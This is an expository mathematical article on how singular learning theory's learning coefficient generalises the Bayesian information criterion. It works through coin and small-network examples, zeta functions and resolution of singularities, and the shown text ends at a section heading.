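# How singular learning theory recovers the Bayesian information criterion for regular models, and what that shows

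## Marginal likelihood, the Laplace approximation and the BIC

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is a formula for choosing among statistical models. A model's score is a measure of how badly it fits the data plus a penalty for the number of its parameters, and the criterion selects the model with the lowest score. Gideon Schwarz introduced it in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (1978). Sumio Watanabe has been developing singular learning theory since the late 1990s for models that break the assumptions behind the BIC, as neural networks usually do. Its central result resembles the BIC, but replaces half the parameter count in Schwarz's formula with a quantity called the learning coefficient.

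In well-behaved models, called regular, the learning coefficient equals half the number of parameters, and Watanabe's formula reduces to Schwarz's, the BIC. This agreement is reassuring, but its significance is unclear because it may be only approximate and because neural networks are mostly not regular. Judging it requires knowing how the BIC is derived and what the derivation assumes.

### Models, priors and the truth

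A statistical model of a coin that may be biased is a family of probability distributions with one adjustable parameter w, the chance of heads, which can be any number from 0 to 1. In general, w is a list of d numbers, and p(x|w) is the probability (or probability density) of an outcome x given parameters w. A prior, φ(w), is a probability density over the parameters that the analyst fixes before looking at any data. For the coin, it might be uniform, with density 1 everywhere from 0 to 1. The true distribution, q(x), is the one the outcomes actually come from. The analyst doesn't observe q directly, only n independent draws from it, X_1 to X_n.

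How well a parameter fits those draws is a matter of its average negative log-likelihood,

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i|w),

where logarithms are natural and lower values mean a better fit. The maximum likelihood estimate ŵ is the parameter at which L_n is lowest. As the data pile up, L_n(w) settles towards its expected value L(w), and w0 denotes a parameter that minimises L. So ŵ is the best parameter for the sample, and w0 the best for the process behind it.

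The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution p(x|w) lies from the true distribution q(x). It is the average of log(q(x)/p(x|w)) over outcomes drawn from q, and it is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The expected loss L(w) equals this divergence plus the entropy of q, which doesn't depend on w, so the same parameters minimise both. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works with the difference K(w) = L(w) − L(w0), which measures the divergence from the best distribution in the model. If the coin is fair, K(0.6) is 0.0204 per toss. Over 100 tosses this adds up to an expected shortfall of 2.04 in log-likelihood, which makes the sample typically about 7.7 times less probable at w = 0.6 than at w = 0.5.

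The Hessian of a function is the d × d matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the function curves in each direction. J denotes the Hessian of L at w0, and J_n denotes the Hessian of L_n at ŵ. For the fair coin, J is the single number 4, and the quadratic approximation at w = 0.6 is ½ · 4 · (0.1)² = 0.0200, close to the true divergence of 0.0204. The Hessian is positive definite when the function curves strictly upward in every direction, like a bowl with no flat valley running through it.

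### What the marginal likelihood penalises

Schwarz's examples of the problem were choosing the degree of a polynomial regression and the order of a Markov chain (how many past steps the next one depends on). A bigger model that contains the smaller one can always fit at least as well, so maximum likelihood, as Schwarz observed, "invariably leads to choosing the highest possible dimension."

The Bayesian alternative is to ask how probable the data were under the model as a whole, before anyone tuned it. That probability is the marginal likelihood: the likelihood of the sample, averaged over the prior. Since the likelihood of the whole sample at w is exp(−nL_n(w)), the marginal likelihood is ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw. The free energy is minus its logarithm,

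F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

and a low free energy means that the data were probable. The name comes from physics. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, sets out the dictionary: the negative log-likelihood corresponds to the energy of a physical system, the posterior distribution to its equilibrium state, and the marginal likelihood to its partition function.

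By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a model is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. If two models start out equally probable, their posterior odds equal the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, called the Bayes factor. This ratio is the exponential of the difference in their free energies.

The marginal likelihood penalises extra parameters, even though its definition has no explicit term for their number. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) traces this to the prior, which must integrate to 1. A larger parameter space spreads the prior more thinly, and most of its mass falls on parameters that fit badly. The average likelihood is therefore lower than the smaller model's, unless the best parameters fit much better than any in the smaller model.

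The integral rarely has a closed form, and estimating it by simulation can be slow. The BIC is a substitute that takes little computation, since it needs only a fitted model and a parameter count. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, describe it as a "rather crude but computationally inexpensive" proxy. They list among its applications choosing the number of components in a mixture and the number of factors in factor analysis. Cavanaugh and Neath (1999), in *Generalizing the Derivation of the Schwarz Information Criterion*, point out that time-series modellers also use it.

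### The Laplace approximation

To approximate F_n for large n, start with the factor n in the exponent. Suppose that L_n is higher by 0.1 at some parameter than at ŵ. With 100 data points the integrand there is smaller than at the peak by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. With 1,000 data points the factor is e^100. So nearly all of the integral comes from a small neighbourhood of ŵ, and only the shape of L_n in that neighbourhood matters. A second-order Taylor expansion describes the shape:

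L_n(w) ≈ L_n(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ J_n (w − ŵ).

There is no first-order term, because the gradient vanishes at a minimum in the interior of the parameter set. Over so small a region a smooth prior hardly varies either, so φ(ŵ) can stand in for φ(w) and come out of the integral along with the constant term. What remains is a Gaussian integral:

∫ exp(−(n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀ J_n (w − ŵ)) dw.

To evaluate it, rotate the axes until they line up with the eigenvectors of J_n. The integral then splits into d separate ones. A direction with curvature j (an eigenvalue of J_n) contributes √(2π/(nj)), and the product over all d directions is (2π/n)^(d/2) · (det J_n)^(−1/2), since the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. Letting each integral run out to infinity, instead of stopping at the edge of the neighbourhood, changes the answer by an exponentially small amount. Take minus the logarithm of everything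 and the result is

F_n ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det J_n − log φ(ŵ).

This is the Laplace approximation, and its error vanishes as n grows. The parameters that matter lie within a distance of order 1/√n from ŵ, where the cubic term of the expansion, multiplied by n, has size 1/√n. But cubic terms take opposite signs on opposite sides of the peak and cancel to first order, which leaves an error of size 1/n. The review *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) gives this rate as O_p(1/n), meaning a random error that stays bounded in probability after multiplication by n. Drton and Plummer quote the slower rate O_p(1/√n) for a version that uses the Fisher information, the expected Hessian of the negative log-likelihood for data from the model itself, in place of J_n. Using J in place of J_n gives a larger error because the curvature of a sample differs from the curvature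 of the process behind it by about 1/√n, but the error still vanishes. Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, expands around the peak of the posterior instead of the likelihood, which also makes no difference in the limit.

Apart from nL_n(ŵ), the formula's terms sum to minus the logarithm of the product of the prior density at ŵ and the effective volume of the peak. This product is roughly the prior probability of parameters that fit about as well as the best one. If the amount of data quadruples, the peak becomes half as wide in every direction, so its volume shrinks by a factor of 2^d, which adds d log 2 to the free energy. The parameter count d enters the formula only through this volume, as the number of directions in which more data narrow the peak.

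### Schwarz's criterion

Look at which terms grow with n. The fit term nL_n(ŵ) grows roughly in proportion to n. The next term contributes (d/2) log n. Everything else, that is −(d/2) log 2π, ½ log det J_n and −log φ(ŵ), settles down to a constant. Keep what grows and drop the rest:

BIC = nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n.

Conventions for scale and sign vary. Cavanaugh and Neath use twice this quantity, as many statistics texts do, while *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) uses the opposite sign, so the model with the highest score is preferred. Every version ranks the models in the same order.

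Schwarz did not expand the integral this far. He worked with exponential families, a large class of distributions that includes the normal and the coin, and he trapped the log-likelihood near its peak between two quadratics, one a little too steep and one a little too shallow. The Gaussian integrals of both contain the same factor n^(−d/2), and so must anything in between. Cavanaugh and Neath ran the same argument without assuming a particular form for the likelihood, or even independent data. Say that the eigenvalues of the Hessian near the optimum lie between c and C, that the prior density is nowhere above B, and that it is at least b near the optimum. On the scale used here, their bounds for large n are

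BIC + (d/2) log(c/2π) − log B ≤ F_n ≤ BIC + (d/2) log(C/2π) − log b + constant,

give or take an arbitrarily small amount. Neither end depends on n relative to the BIC. Hence the free energy and the BIC can differ, but the difference stays bounded however much data arrive, which is what O_p(1) means. The bounds also show where trouble would come from: if c were zero, the left-hand side would be minus infinity, and nothing would stop the free energy from falling further and further below the BIC.

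The criterion omits the prior φ. Schwarz presented this as a strength, since people can use the criterion without specifying a prior. The omission is also why the criterion can't match the free energy exactly.

The obvious alternative to the BIC was Hirotugu Akaike's criterion, which aims at good prediction and uses a penalty of d instead of (d/2) log n. Schwarz's penalty is larger when there are at least eight observations. As n grows, the probability that the BIC selects the smallest true model approaches one, provided the candidates include a true model. This property, called consistency, doesn't explain the formula. Drton and Plummer note that a wide range of penalties would achieve it, and that the specific form (d/2) log n comes from approximating the marginal likelihood.

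### A hundred tosses of a coin

The coin is one of the few cases in which anybody can check all this exactly. Toss it 100 times, get 50 heads, and use the uniform prior. The marginal likelihood of that particular sequence is

∫ w^50 (1 − w)^50 dw = 50! · 50! / 101!,

and minus its logarithm is 71.399. For the Laplace approximation, the fit term is 100 log 2 = 69.315, the term ½ log(100/2π) adds 1.384, the Hessian is 4 and so adds ½ log 4 = 0.693, and the prior adds nothing, since log 1 = 0. The total is 71.392. The BIC keeps the 69.315 and adds ½ log 100 = 2.303, which makes 71.617.

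So the Laplace approximation is off by less than 0.01 and the BIC by about 0.22. With more tosses, still half of them heads, the Laplace error shrinks toward zero but the BIC error does not.

| Tosses | Exact free energy | Laplace | BIC | BIC minus exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.927 | 7.857 | 8.083 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 71.399 | 71.392 | 71.617 | 0.218 |
| 1,000 | 696.376 | 696.375 | 696.601 | 0.225 |
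| 10,000 | 6,935.851 | 6,935.851 | 6,936.077 | 0.226 |

The Laplace error shrinks towards zero as about 3/(4n). The BIC's gap instead rises towards ½ log(π/2), or about 0.226, which is made up of the constants that Schwarz dropped. His proposition covers this case, in which the sample average stays fixed as n grows. Cavanaugh and Neath did not need that simplification.

The BIC's permanent error of 0.226 matters little for choosing between models. Compare the model with a rival that has no free parameter and assumes the coin is fair. The rival's free energy is 69.315, so after 100 balanced tosses the exact odds in its favour are 8.0 to 1, while the BIC gives 10 to 1. After a million balanced tosses the exact odds are about 800 to 1 and the BIC gives 1,000 to 1. The BIC is still too high by a factor of 1.25, but both results strongly favour the rival. The error matters more if the BIC is used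 to estimate the free energy itself, because it doesn't vanish as the data grow and it depends on the coin. With a uniform prior it tends to ½ log(2πŵ(1 − ŵ)), so for a coin that comes up heads nine times in ten the BIC ends up too low by 0.285.

A normal prior centred on ŵ with inverse covariance J_n would close the gap, because its height at the centre cancels the leftover constants. *A Parsimonious Tour* credits Kass and Wasserman, and Raftery, both in 1995, with the result that under a special data-dependent prior the BIC's error shrinks like 1/√n. A prior that depends on the data isn't strictly a prior. *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) gives a more acceptable interpretation, in which the analyst sets aside about one observation's worth of data, forms a prior from it and computes the marginal likelihood on the rest.

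### What the derivation assumed

Each step above leaned on a condition, and the coin can be made to break them.

The expansion needed a single best parameter in the interior of the parameter set. If a two-headed coin is tossed 100 times, ŵ is at the boundary, w = 1, where the likelihood w^100 has a steep slope instead of a rounded top. The exact free energy is log 101 = 4.615, but the BIC is 2.303. The gap widens with every toss, because the free energy grows like log n and the BIC like ½ log n. Having more than one best parameter is less serious if they are isolated points. Two equal peaks double the integral and lower the free energy by log 2, which is another bounded error. If the best parameters form a curve, the error is no longer bounded.

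The Laplace approximation requires the prior to be positive at the optimum. If the uniform prior is replaced by 12(w − ½)², the prior is zero at w = ½, the maximum likelihood estimate for 50 heads in 100 tosses, and the Laplace formula contains −log 0. The integral remains finite and gives a free energy of 74.935, more than 3 above the BIC, with a penalty that approaches (3/2) log n instead of ½ log n. *Information-based inference* assumes an uninformative prior at this step, which is a stronger condition than the argument needs. The bounds of Cavanaugh and Neath require only a prior density that is bounded everywhere and stays away from zero near the optimum.

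The Laplace approximation also requires the Hessian to be positive definite. Suppose we describe the same coin with two parameters a and b, each uniform between 0 and 1, and let the chance of heads be their average. After 50 heads in 100, every pair with a + b = 1 fits equally well. The best parameters form a line, the Hessian is zero along it, and ½ log det J_n is minus infinity. The exact free energy is 70.788, while the BIC, with d = 2, is 73.920. More data narrow the peak only across the line, so the redundant parameter adds no extra penalty to the marginal likelihood. The BIC adds one anyway, so this time it is too high by an amount that grows like ½ log n.

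Rao works out the same thing for linear regressions with d coefficients when the data can constrain only r combinations of them. The exact free energy has a penalty of (r/2) log n, so the BIC's penalty is too large by ((d − r)/2) log n. In simulations with d = 6, the discrepancy was largest at r = 1 and disappeared at r = 6, where the regression is ordinary.

Finally, d stayed fixed while n grew. If every ten tosses come from a new coin with its own parameter, the Laplace approximation has a separate error for each coin (0.07 for five heads in ten), and the total error grows with n instead of shrinking.

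### Regular, singular and realizable

Statisticians call a case regular when these conditions hold, but Watanabe uses the word in two senses, sometimes within one paper. In the abstract of the 2012 paper, a model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every parameter. A few pages later, the word describes a relation between a true distribution and a model. The true distribution q is regular for the model if exactly one parameter w0 minimises the expected loss and the Hessian J is positive definite at w0. In both senses, singular means not regular.

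From here on, "regular" and "singular" describe the relation between a truth and a model. The free energy depends on the model's behavior near the best parameters, and the truth determines where those are. A model can have singular points in its parameter set and still behave like a regular one if the truth is far from them.

Drton and Plummer illustrate this with a mixture of two normal distributions of variance 1, which has three parameters: the two means and the mixing weight. They simulated data from such a mixture, with 40 per cent centred on −2 and 60 per cent on 2, generating 200 data sets at each of several sample sizes between 50 and 100. They estimated each marginal likelihood from ten million draws from the prior. On the scale of the free energy, the penalty grew by 1.49 for each unit of log n, close to half the parameter count, 1.5. When they kept the same model but drew the data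 from a single standard normal distribution, the rate dropped to 0.81. The theory for singular models predicts 0.75. The sample sizes span less than one unit of log n, so the second decimal of each estimate is not very reliable, but the difference between the two estimates is too big to be an artefact of the narrow range.

The mixture gives a single bell curve centred on 0 whenever both means are 0, whatever the weight. It also does so when a component centred on 0 has all the weight, wherever the other one is. So the best parameters form lines, as with the two-parameter coin. When the data come from a real mixture, the only ambiguity is which component comes first. Strictly, this still violates the demand for a unique w0, since swapping the labels gives a second, equally good parameter. But the two parameters are isolated points with proper bowls around them, and a rule such as "the smaller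 mean comes first" removes the duplicate, so the case is regular in every way that matters here.

A true distribution q(x) is realizable by a model if the model contains it, meaning that q(x) = p(x|w0) for some w0. In that case K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution, and its Hessian at w0 equals the Fisher information. A true distribution can be regular without being realizable. For example, when a normal distribution with known variance is fitted to skewed data, exactly one mean minimizes the loss and the minimum is nondegenerate, but no mean reproduces the data's true distribution. The derivation of the BIC does not require the model to contain the true distribution, and the conditions of Cavanaugh and Neath explicitly allow for misspecified models.

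Watanabe's theory covers singular cases, where the Hessian is degenerate, and its formula for the free energy has the learning coefficient in place of d/2. Neural networks are usually singular, because many different settings of their weights compute the same function. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to keep AI systems working as their designers intend, have therefore begun to apply the theory to neural networks. Watanabe discusses this work in the 2024 review, including attempts to use the learning coefficient to track how a network's internal structure develops during training.

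## The learning coefficient and its multiplicity

For large n, the free energy is

F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

Here λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and m is its multiplicity, a whole number from 1 to d. In a regular model λ is d/2 and m is 1, so the log log term drops out and the penalty is Schwarz's (d/2) log n. The fit term uses w0 instead of the maximum likelihood estimate ŵ, so an analyst can't compute it directly. The last term is random, but its distribution converges to a fixed one as n grows.

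The theorem took about a decade to reach this form. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) credits Watanabe with bringing λ into statistics, in papers starting in 1999. According to Watanabe's 2012 paper, a 2001 paper found the average free energy for cases where the true distribution is singular and the model contains it, and his 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, dealt with the free energy of an individual random sample. A 2010 paper extended the result to true distributions outside the model. The 2012 paper, published in a journal in 2013, added a way to estimate the free energy without knowing λ.

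### Why prior volume sets the penalty

Take the fit term nL_n(w0) out of the free energy. What is left is minus the logarithm of an average, over the prior, of exp(−n(L_n(w) − L_n(w0))). Ignore sampling noise for the moment and replace the difference L_n(w) − L_n(w0) by its expected value, K(w). The penalty is then −log Z(n), where

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

As in the Laplace approximation, parameters with nK much larger than 1 contribute almost nothing, so Z(n) is roughly the prior probability of the parameters whose divergence K is below 1/n. With n observations, we can't reliably distinguish these parameters from the best ones.

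To make this exact, let v(ε) be the prior volume of the parameters with K(w) ≤ ε, meaning the total prior probability of that set. Writing exp(−nK) as the integral of e^(−s) from s = nK upwards and swapping the order of integration gives

Z(n) = ∫ e^(−s) v(s/n) ds,

with s running from 0 to infinity. This is an average of v over tolerances of order 1/n. If v(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, then Z(n) shrinks like n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm grows like λ log n. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes the penalty as the price of not knowing w0. The price is low when a large share of the prior already lies close to an optimal parameter.

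The same quantity appears in data compression. A sender can transmit n data points by first naming a distribution from the model and then encoding the data with it. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, give short names to distributions that occupy a lot of parameter volume, so the name of a distribution to within a tolerance ε has length about −log v(ε). A coarse tolerance makes the encoded data longer, while a very fine one lengthens the name with precision that n observations can't justify. The best tolerance is of order 1/n. For data with finitely many possible values, they prove that the total excess length is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a bounded random error.

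Restoring the sampling noise changes only the bounded term. The average log-likelihood ratio over n observations fluctuates by about 1/√n times the standard deviation of a single ratio. The theorem requires this standard deviation to be at most of order √K near the optimal parameters, so multiplying the average by n gives a fluctuation of order at most √(nK). The parameters that contribute most to the marginal likelihood have nK of order 1, so the noise there is at most of order 1, however large n is.

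### The volume exponent

The definition of λ that fits this argument best is the rate at which v(ε) shrinks. For small ε,

v(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant. A smaller λ means that good parameters are more plentiful, and a larger m makes them slightly more plentiful still.

Suppose a model has one parameter w, with a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1. If K = w², then K ≤ ε means w lies within √ε of zero, so v(ε) = √ε and λ = ½. If K = w⁴, then w can be as far from zero as ε^(1/4), so v(ε) = ε^(1/4) and λ = ¼. In both cases m = 1. Dividing ε by 16 leaves a quarter of the volume in the first case and half in the second. Both models have one parameter, but the penalty is ½ log n for w² and ¼ log n for w⁴. The online introduction *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* treats 2λ as an effective dimension, which is ½ for w⁴.

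A coin model can have a divergence K that grows as the fourth power of its parameter. Suppose the coin is fair and the model sets the chance of heads to (1 + w²)/2. K is approximately quadratic in the chance's distance from ½, which is w²/2, so K is about w⁴/2 near w = 0. (A constant factor like the ½ changes c but not λ.) The uniform prior on w matters here because it concentrates probability on chances of heads near ½. An analyst who instead put a uniform prior on the chance itself, from ½ to 1, would get λ = ½ from the same set of distributions. Strictly, then, λ depends on the truth, the model and the prior.

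The three coins that broke the Laplace approximation in the previous section have exponents of their own:

- For the two-headed coin, K(w) = −log w, so v(ε) = 1 − e^(−ε), which is about ε, and λ = 1.
- Under the prior 12(w − ½)², the prior probability within a distance δ of the fair coin is 8δ³. Since δ is proportional to √ε, λ = 3/2.
- For the coin with two redundant parameters, the good parameters form a strip around the line a + b = 1 with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½.

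These match the growth rates of log n, (3/2) log n and ½ log n from the exact integrals. In the first two cases, λ is larger than d/2, half the parameter count, because the optimum is on the boundary or the prior is zero there. Watanabe states in the 2024 review that for interior optima with a positive prior, λ is strictly below d/2 whenever the Hessian at some optimal parameter is degenerate.

### Poles of the zeta function

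Volumes are hard to compute in many dimensions. Watanabe's proofs get at λ through a function of one complex variable z,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

which goes back to the mathematician Israel Gelfand. For positive z nothing unusual happens. For negative z, K(w)^z is infinite at the optimal parameters, and the integral stays finite only if there is little enough volume around them.

When K = w², the integral equals 1/(2z + 1), which goes to infinity as z falls to −½. When K = w⁴, it equals 1/(4z + 1), which goes to infinity as z falls to −¼. Such a point is called a pole, and in both cases the pole is at −λ. This holds generally, because a volume that shrinks like ε^λ contributes a term proportional to 1/(z + λ). If the volume also has the factor (log(1/ε))^(m−1), the term becomes proportional to 1/(z + λ)^m, which has a pole of order m.

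In the first example, the integral diverges for z below −½, but the formula 1/(2z + 1) is still defined there. Extending a function this way is called analytic continuation. Under the theorem's conditions, this continuation always exists, and all its poles are negative rational numbers (*A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem*, 2009). The pole nearest zero is −λ. Some papers, including Lin's *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010), use K^(−z) instead, so their poles are positive and the smallest is λ.

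Lin uses the zeta function to show that the exponent can depend on the boundary of the parameter set. The example is the function xy² near the corner x = y = 0, with both variables at least zero. The exponent is 2/3 if the parameter set contains only points with x ≤ y, but ½ if it contains only points with y ≤ x. The two wedges share the same corner and have the same area, but the second has more of its area near the line y = 0, where xy² is flattest.

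### Two parameters multiplied together

Let K = a²b² on the square −1 ≤ a, b ≤ 1, again with a uniform prior. Up to a constant factor, this is the divergence for a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, when the true output is pure noise with mean zero. The optimal parameters form a cross made up of the two axes, a = 0 and b = 0.

By symmetry it's enough to look at the quarter of the square where a and b are positive. There K ≤ ε means ab ≤ √ε, and the area of that region is √ε + √ε log(1/√ε). So

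v(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

which gives λ = ½ and m = 2. The zeta function agrees. It splits into two identical factors, 1/(2z + 1) for each parameter, and their product has a pole of order 2 at −½. Half the parameter count would be 1.

How good is the expansion at realistic sample sizes? In this example Z(n) is easy to work out. The product p = ab of two uniform numbers between 0 and 1 has the density −log p, so

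Z(n) = ∫ exp(−np²)(−log p) dp,

where p runs from 0 to 1. Substituting s = √n · p turns this into

Z(n) = (1/√n) ∫ e^(−s²) (½ log n − log s) ds.

The upper limit is now √n, and extending it to infinity changes almost nothing. Two standard integrals finish the job. The integral of e^(−s²) from zero to infinity is √π/2, and the integral of e^(−s²) log s is −(√π/4)(γ + 2 log 2), where γ is Euler's constant, 0.577. Since γ + 2 log 2 is 1.96,

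Z(n) ≈ √π (log n + 1.96) / (4√n).

The negative logarithm of this is ½ log n − log(log n + 1.96) + 0.814. The theorem's expansion has log log n where the exact answer has log(log n + 1.96), and the 0.814 is part of its bounded term.

| n | −log Z(n) | ½ log n − log log n | Difference | ½ log n alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.23 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 2.30 |
| 10⁴ | 3.01 | 2.38 | 0.62 | 4.61 |
| 10⁶ | 4.96 | 4.28 | 0.68 | 6.91 |

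The difference stays bounded, as the theorem implies, but it converges slowly to its limit of 0.814. Getting within 0.1 of the limit takes about 130 million data points, and getting within 0.01 takes about 10^85. Estimating λ from the growth of the free energy can therefore give too low a value. The true λ is 0.5, but −log Z(n) rises by 0.38 for each unit of log n between n = 100 and n = 10⁴, and by 0.43 between 10⁴ and 10⁶. The theorem doesn't give a sample size beyond which the limit is a good approximation. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), which develops a version for finite samples, calls Watanabe's theory "inherently asymptotic" for that reason.

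### Resolution of singularities

The last example was easy because K was a product of powers of single parameters. Suppose more generally that K is w_1^(2k_1) · … · w_d^(2k_d) and that the prior density is proportional to |w_1|^(h_1) · … · |w_d|^(h_d), where the k_j and h_j are whole numbers, possibly zero. The zeta function then splits into one factor for each parameter. Up to a constant, parameter j contributes 1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1), which has a pole at −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). Hence

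λ = the smallest of the numbers (h_j + 1)/(2k_j),

and m is how many parameters attain that minimum. (A parameter with k_j = 0 has no effect on K and doesn't count.) The coin with the vanishing prior has k = 1 and h = 2, which gives 3/2 again.

Most divergences aren't products, but in 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a change of variables can always turn an analytic divergence into one. A function is analytic if a convergent power series describes it near every point. Hironaka's theorem is about resolution of singularities, which are points such as the centre of the cross above, where the set of optimal parameters isn't a smooth curve or surface.

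Polar coordinates illustrate the idea. Substituting x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ turns x² + y² into r², a power of a single variable. The substitution also stretches areas by a factor of r, and when r = 0 it sends every angle to the same point, the origin. Hironaka's substitutions, w = g(u), have these same features. They may collapse many points into one on the optimal set, but are one-to-one everywhere else. The new space usually needs several overlapping coordinate systems, called charts. In every chart, K(g(u)) is a product of even powers of the coordinates. The stretching factor (the Jacobian determinant of g), multiplied by the prior, is also a product of powers, up to a positive factor that doesn't affect λ.

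Each chart therefore has a list of exponents k_j and h_j. The learning coefficient λ is the smallest (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all the charts, and its multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum within a single chart. Watanabe's papers define λ this way and derive the volume law from it. Algebraic geometers already called this number the real log canonical threshold. Many substitutions resolve the same K, but they all give the same λ and m because the volume v(ε) doesn't depend on the coordinates used to measure it.

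Hironaka's theorem guarantees that the volume law holds when K is analytic, and that λ exists and is a positive rational number, however complicated the set of optimal parameters. Without analyticity, the law can fail. For example, K = exp(−1/w²) is smooth but not analytic at zero. In this case v(ε) shrinks like 1/√(log(1/ε)), which is slower than any positive power of ε, so there is no learning coefficient.

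Even with the theorem, λ is hard to calculate. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, call an explicit resolution "notoriously difficult and generally impractical" to compute. They present what they believe is the first algorithm that always finishes with the exact value for a polynomial K, but it handles only two parameters. For models with more parameters, researchers have either derived λ by hand, one family at a time, or estimated it by sampling.

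Watanabe's 2024 review lists several shortcuts for finding the learning coefficient λ. If K is a sum of two functions with separate parameters and separate priors, their learning coefficients add. If K is a product of two such functions, its learning coefficient is the smaller of the two. For example, K = a² + b² has λ = ½ + ½ = 1, and K = a²b² has λ = ½.

### A network with three parameters

Watanabe's own worked example is a neural network with parameters a, b and c and divergence

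K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴.

One network that behaves this way has a single hidden unit with the activation function σ(t) = t + t², and a direct connection from input to output. It computes aσ(bx) + cx = (ab + c)x + ab²x². If the true output is noise around zero, the network does best when both coefficients are zero, which happens when c = 0 and at least one of a and b is 0. The optimal parameters therefore form a cross again, now in three-dimensional space. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, K is a weighted sum of the squared coefficients, and the weights are constants that don't affect λ.

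Watanabe resolves K with four charts. Chart 3 sets a = u₁, b = u₂ and c = u₁u₂(u₂u₃ − 1). Then ab + c = u₁u₂²u₃ and ab² = u₁u₂², so K = u₁²u₂⁴(1 + u₃²), a product of powers times a factor that is never zero. The Jacobian is the derivative of c with respect to u₃, which is u₁u₂². Each coordinate gives a ratio (h + 1)/(2k). For u₁, 2k = 2 and h = 1, so the ratio is 1. For u₂, 2k = 4 and h = 2, so the ratio is ¾. The ratios for the other charts are calculated the same way.

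| Chart | a, b, c | K | Jacobian (up to sign) | (h + 1)/(2k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁u₃, u₂, u₃ | u₃²[(u₁u₂ + 1)² + u₁²u₂⁴] | u₃ | u₃: 1 |
| 2 | u₁, u₂u₃, u₁(1 − u₂)u₃ | u₁²u₃²(1 + u₂⁴u₃²) | u₁u₃ | u₁: 1, u₃: 1 |
| 3 | u₁, u₂, u₁u₂(u₂u₃ − 1) | u₁²u₂⁴(1 + u₃²) | u₁u₂² | u₁: 1, u₂: ¾ |
| 4 | u₁, u₂u₃, u₁u₂u₃(u₃ − 1) | u₁²u₂²u₃⁴(1 + u₂²) | u₁u₂u₃² | u₁: 1, u₂: 1, u₃: ¾ |

The minimum is ¾. Charts 3 and 4 both attain it, but each does so with only one coordinate, so λ = ¾ and m = 1. (The paper has two misprints, in the last factor of K in chart 2 and in the Jacobian of chart 4. The table corrects them, and λ is the same either way.)

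The shortcuts confirm the answer. Substituting c′ = c + ab, which leaves volumes unchanged, gives K = c′² + a²b⁴. The first term contributes ½. The second is a product of a², with coefficient ½, and b⁴, with coefficient ¼, so it contributes the smaller of the two, ¼. The total is ½ + ¼ = ¾.

This integral has no log log term, and it also approaches its asymptotic form much faster than the integral for a²b². Under a uniform prior on the cube from −1 to 1, −log Z(n) equals ¾ log n − 0.47 plus an error that shrinks like n^(−1/4) and is 0.05 at n = 10⁴.

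Half this network's parameter count is 1.5, which is twice its learning coefficient. At a million data points, the BIC's penalty would be 20.7, compared with 10.4 from the theorem. Ignoring bounded terms, the BIC would understate the evidence for this network by a factor of about 30,000.

The rank of the Hessian counts only the directions in which K curves to second order. Using half this rank instead of half the number of parameters works for the coin with two redundant parameters, but it fails here, where the rank differs between optimal points. At optimal points with b ≠ 0, the rank is 2, and half of that is 1. At optimal points with b = 0, including the centre of the cross, the rank is 1, and half of that is 0.5.

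At an optimal point with b = 0 and a ≠ 0, the Hessian's rank misses the contribution of the b direction. If b changes while c is adjusted to keep ab + c at zero, the network's output changes because the coefficient ab² is no longer zero. But K rises only as b⁴, so its second derivative in that direction is zero. The volume of parameters with K below a given threshold still shrinks in that direction, in proportion to the fourth root of the threshold, which adds the missing ¼. Around optimal points with b ≠ 0, the rank gives the correct local learning coefficient, which is 1. But Lin proves that the coefficient for the whole parameter set is the minimum of the local ones, so it is the ¾ found near b = 0.

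The rank still bounds the local learning coefficient. At an interior point with a positive prior, each of the r directions in which K curves contributes ½. In the remaining d − r directions, K can't start with a cubic term, because it would then be negative on one side. It therefore grows no faster than a fourth power, and each of these directions contributes at most ¼. Hence the local learning coefficient is at least r/2 and at most (d + r)/4. Graziani (2026) uses the upper bound in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* to study networks whose activation functions are powers. For the three-parameter network at b = 0, the bounds are 0.5 and 1.

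The bounds can be far apart, and where λ falls between them may depend on the true function. One of Graziani's examples is a network with one input, one hidden unit and two weights, which computes b(ax)^s for a fixed whole number s of at least 2. λ is ½ if the true function is a nonzero multiple of x^s that the network can compute with weights inside the allowed range, and 1/(2s) if the true function is zero. With s = 10, the penalty in the zero case is only 0.05 log n.

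## Why a regular model has learning coefficient d/2

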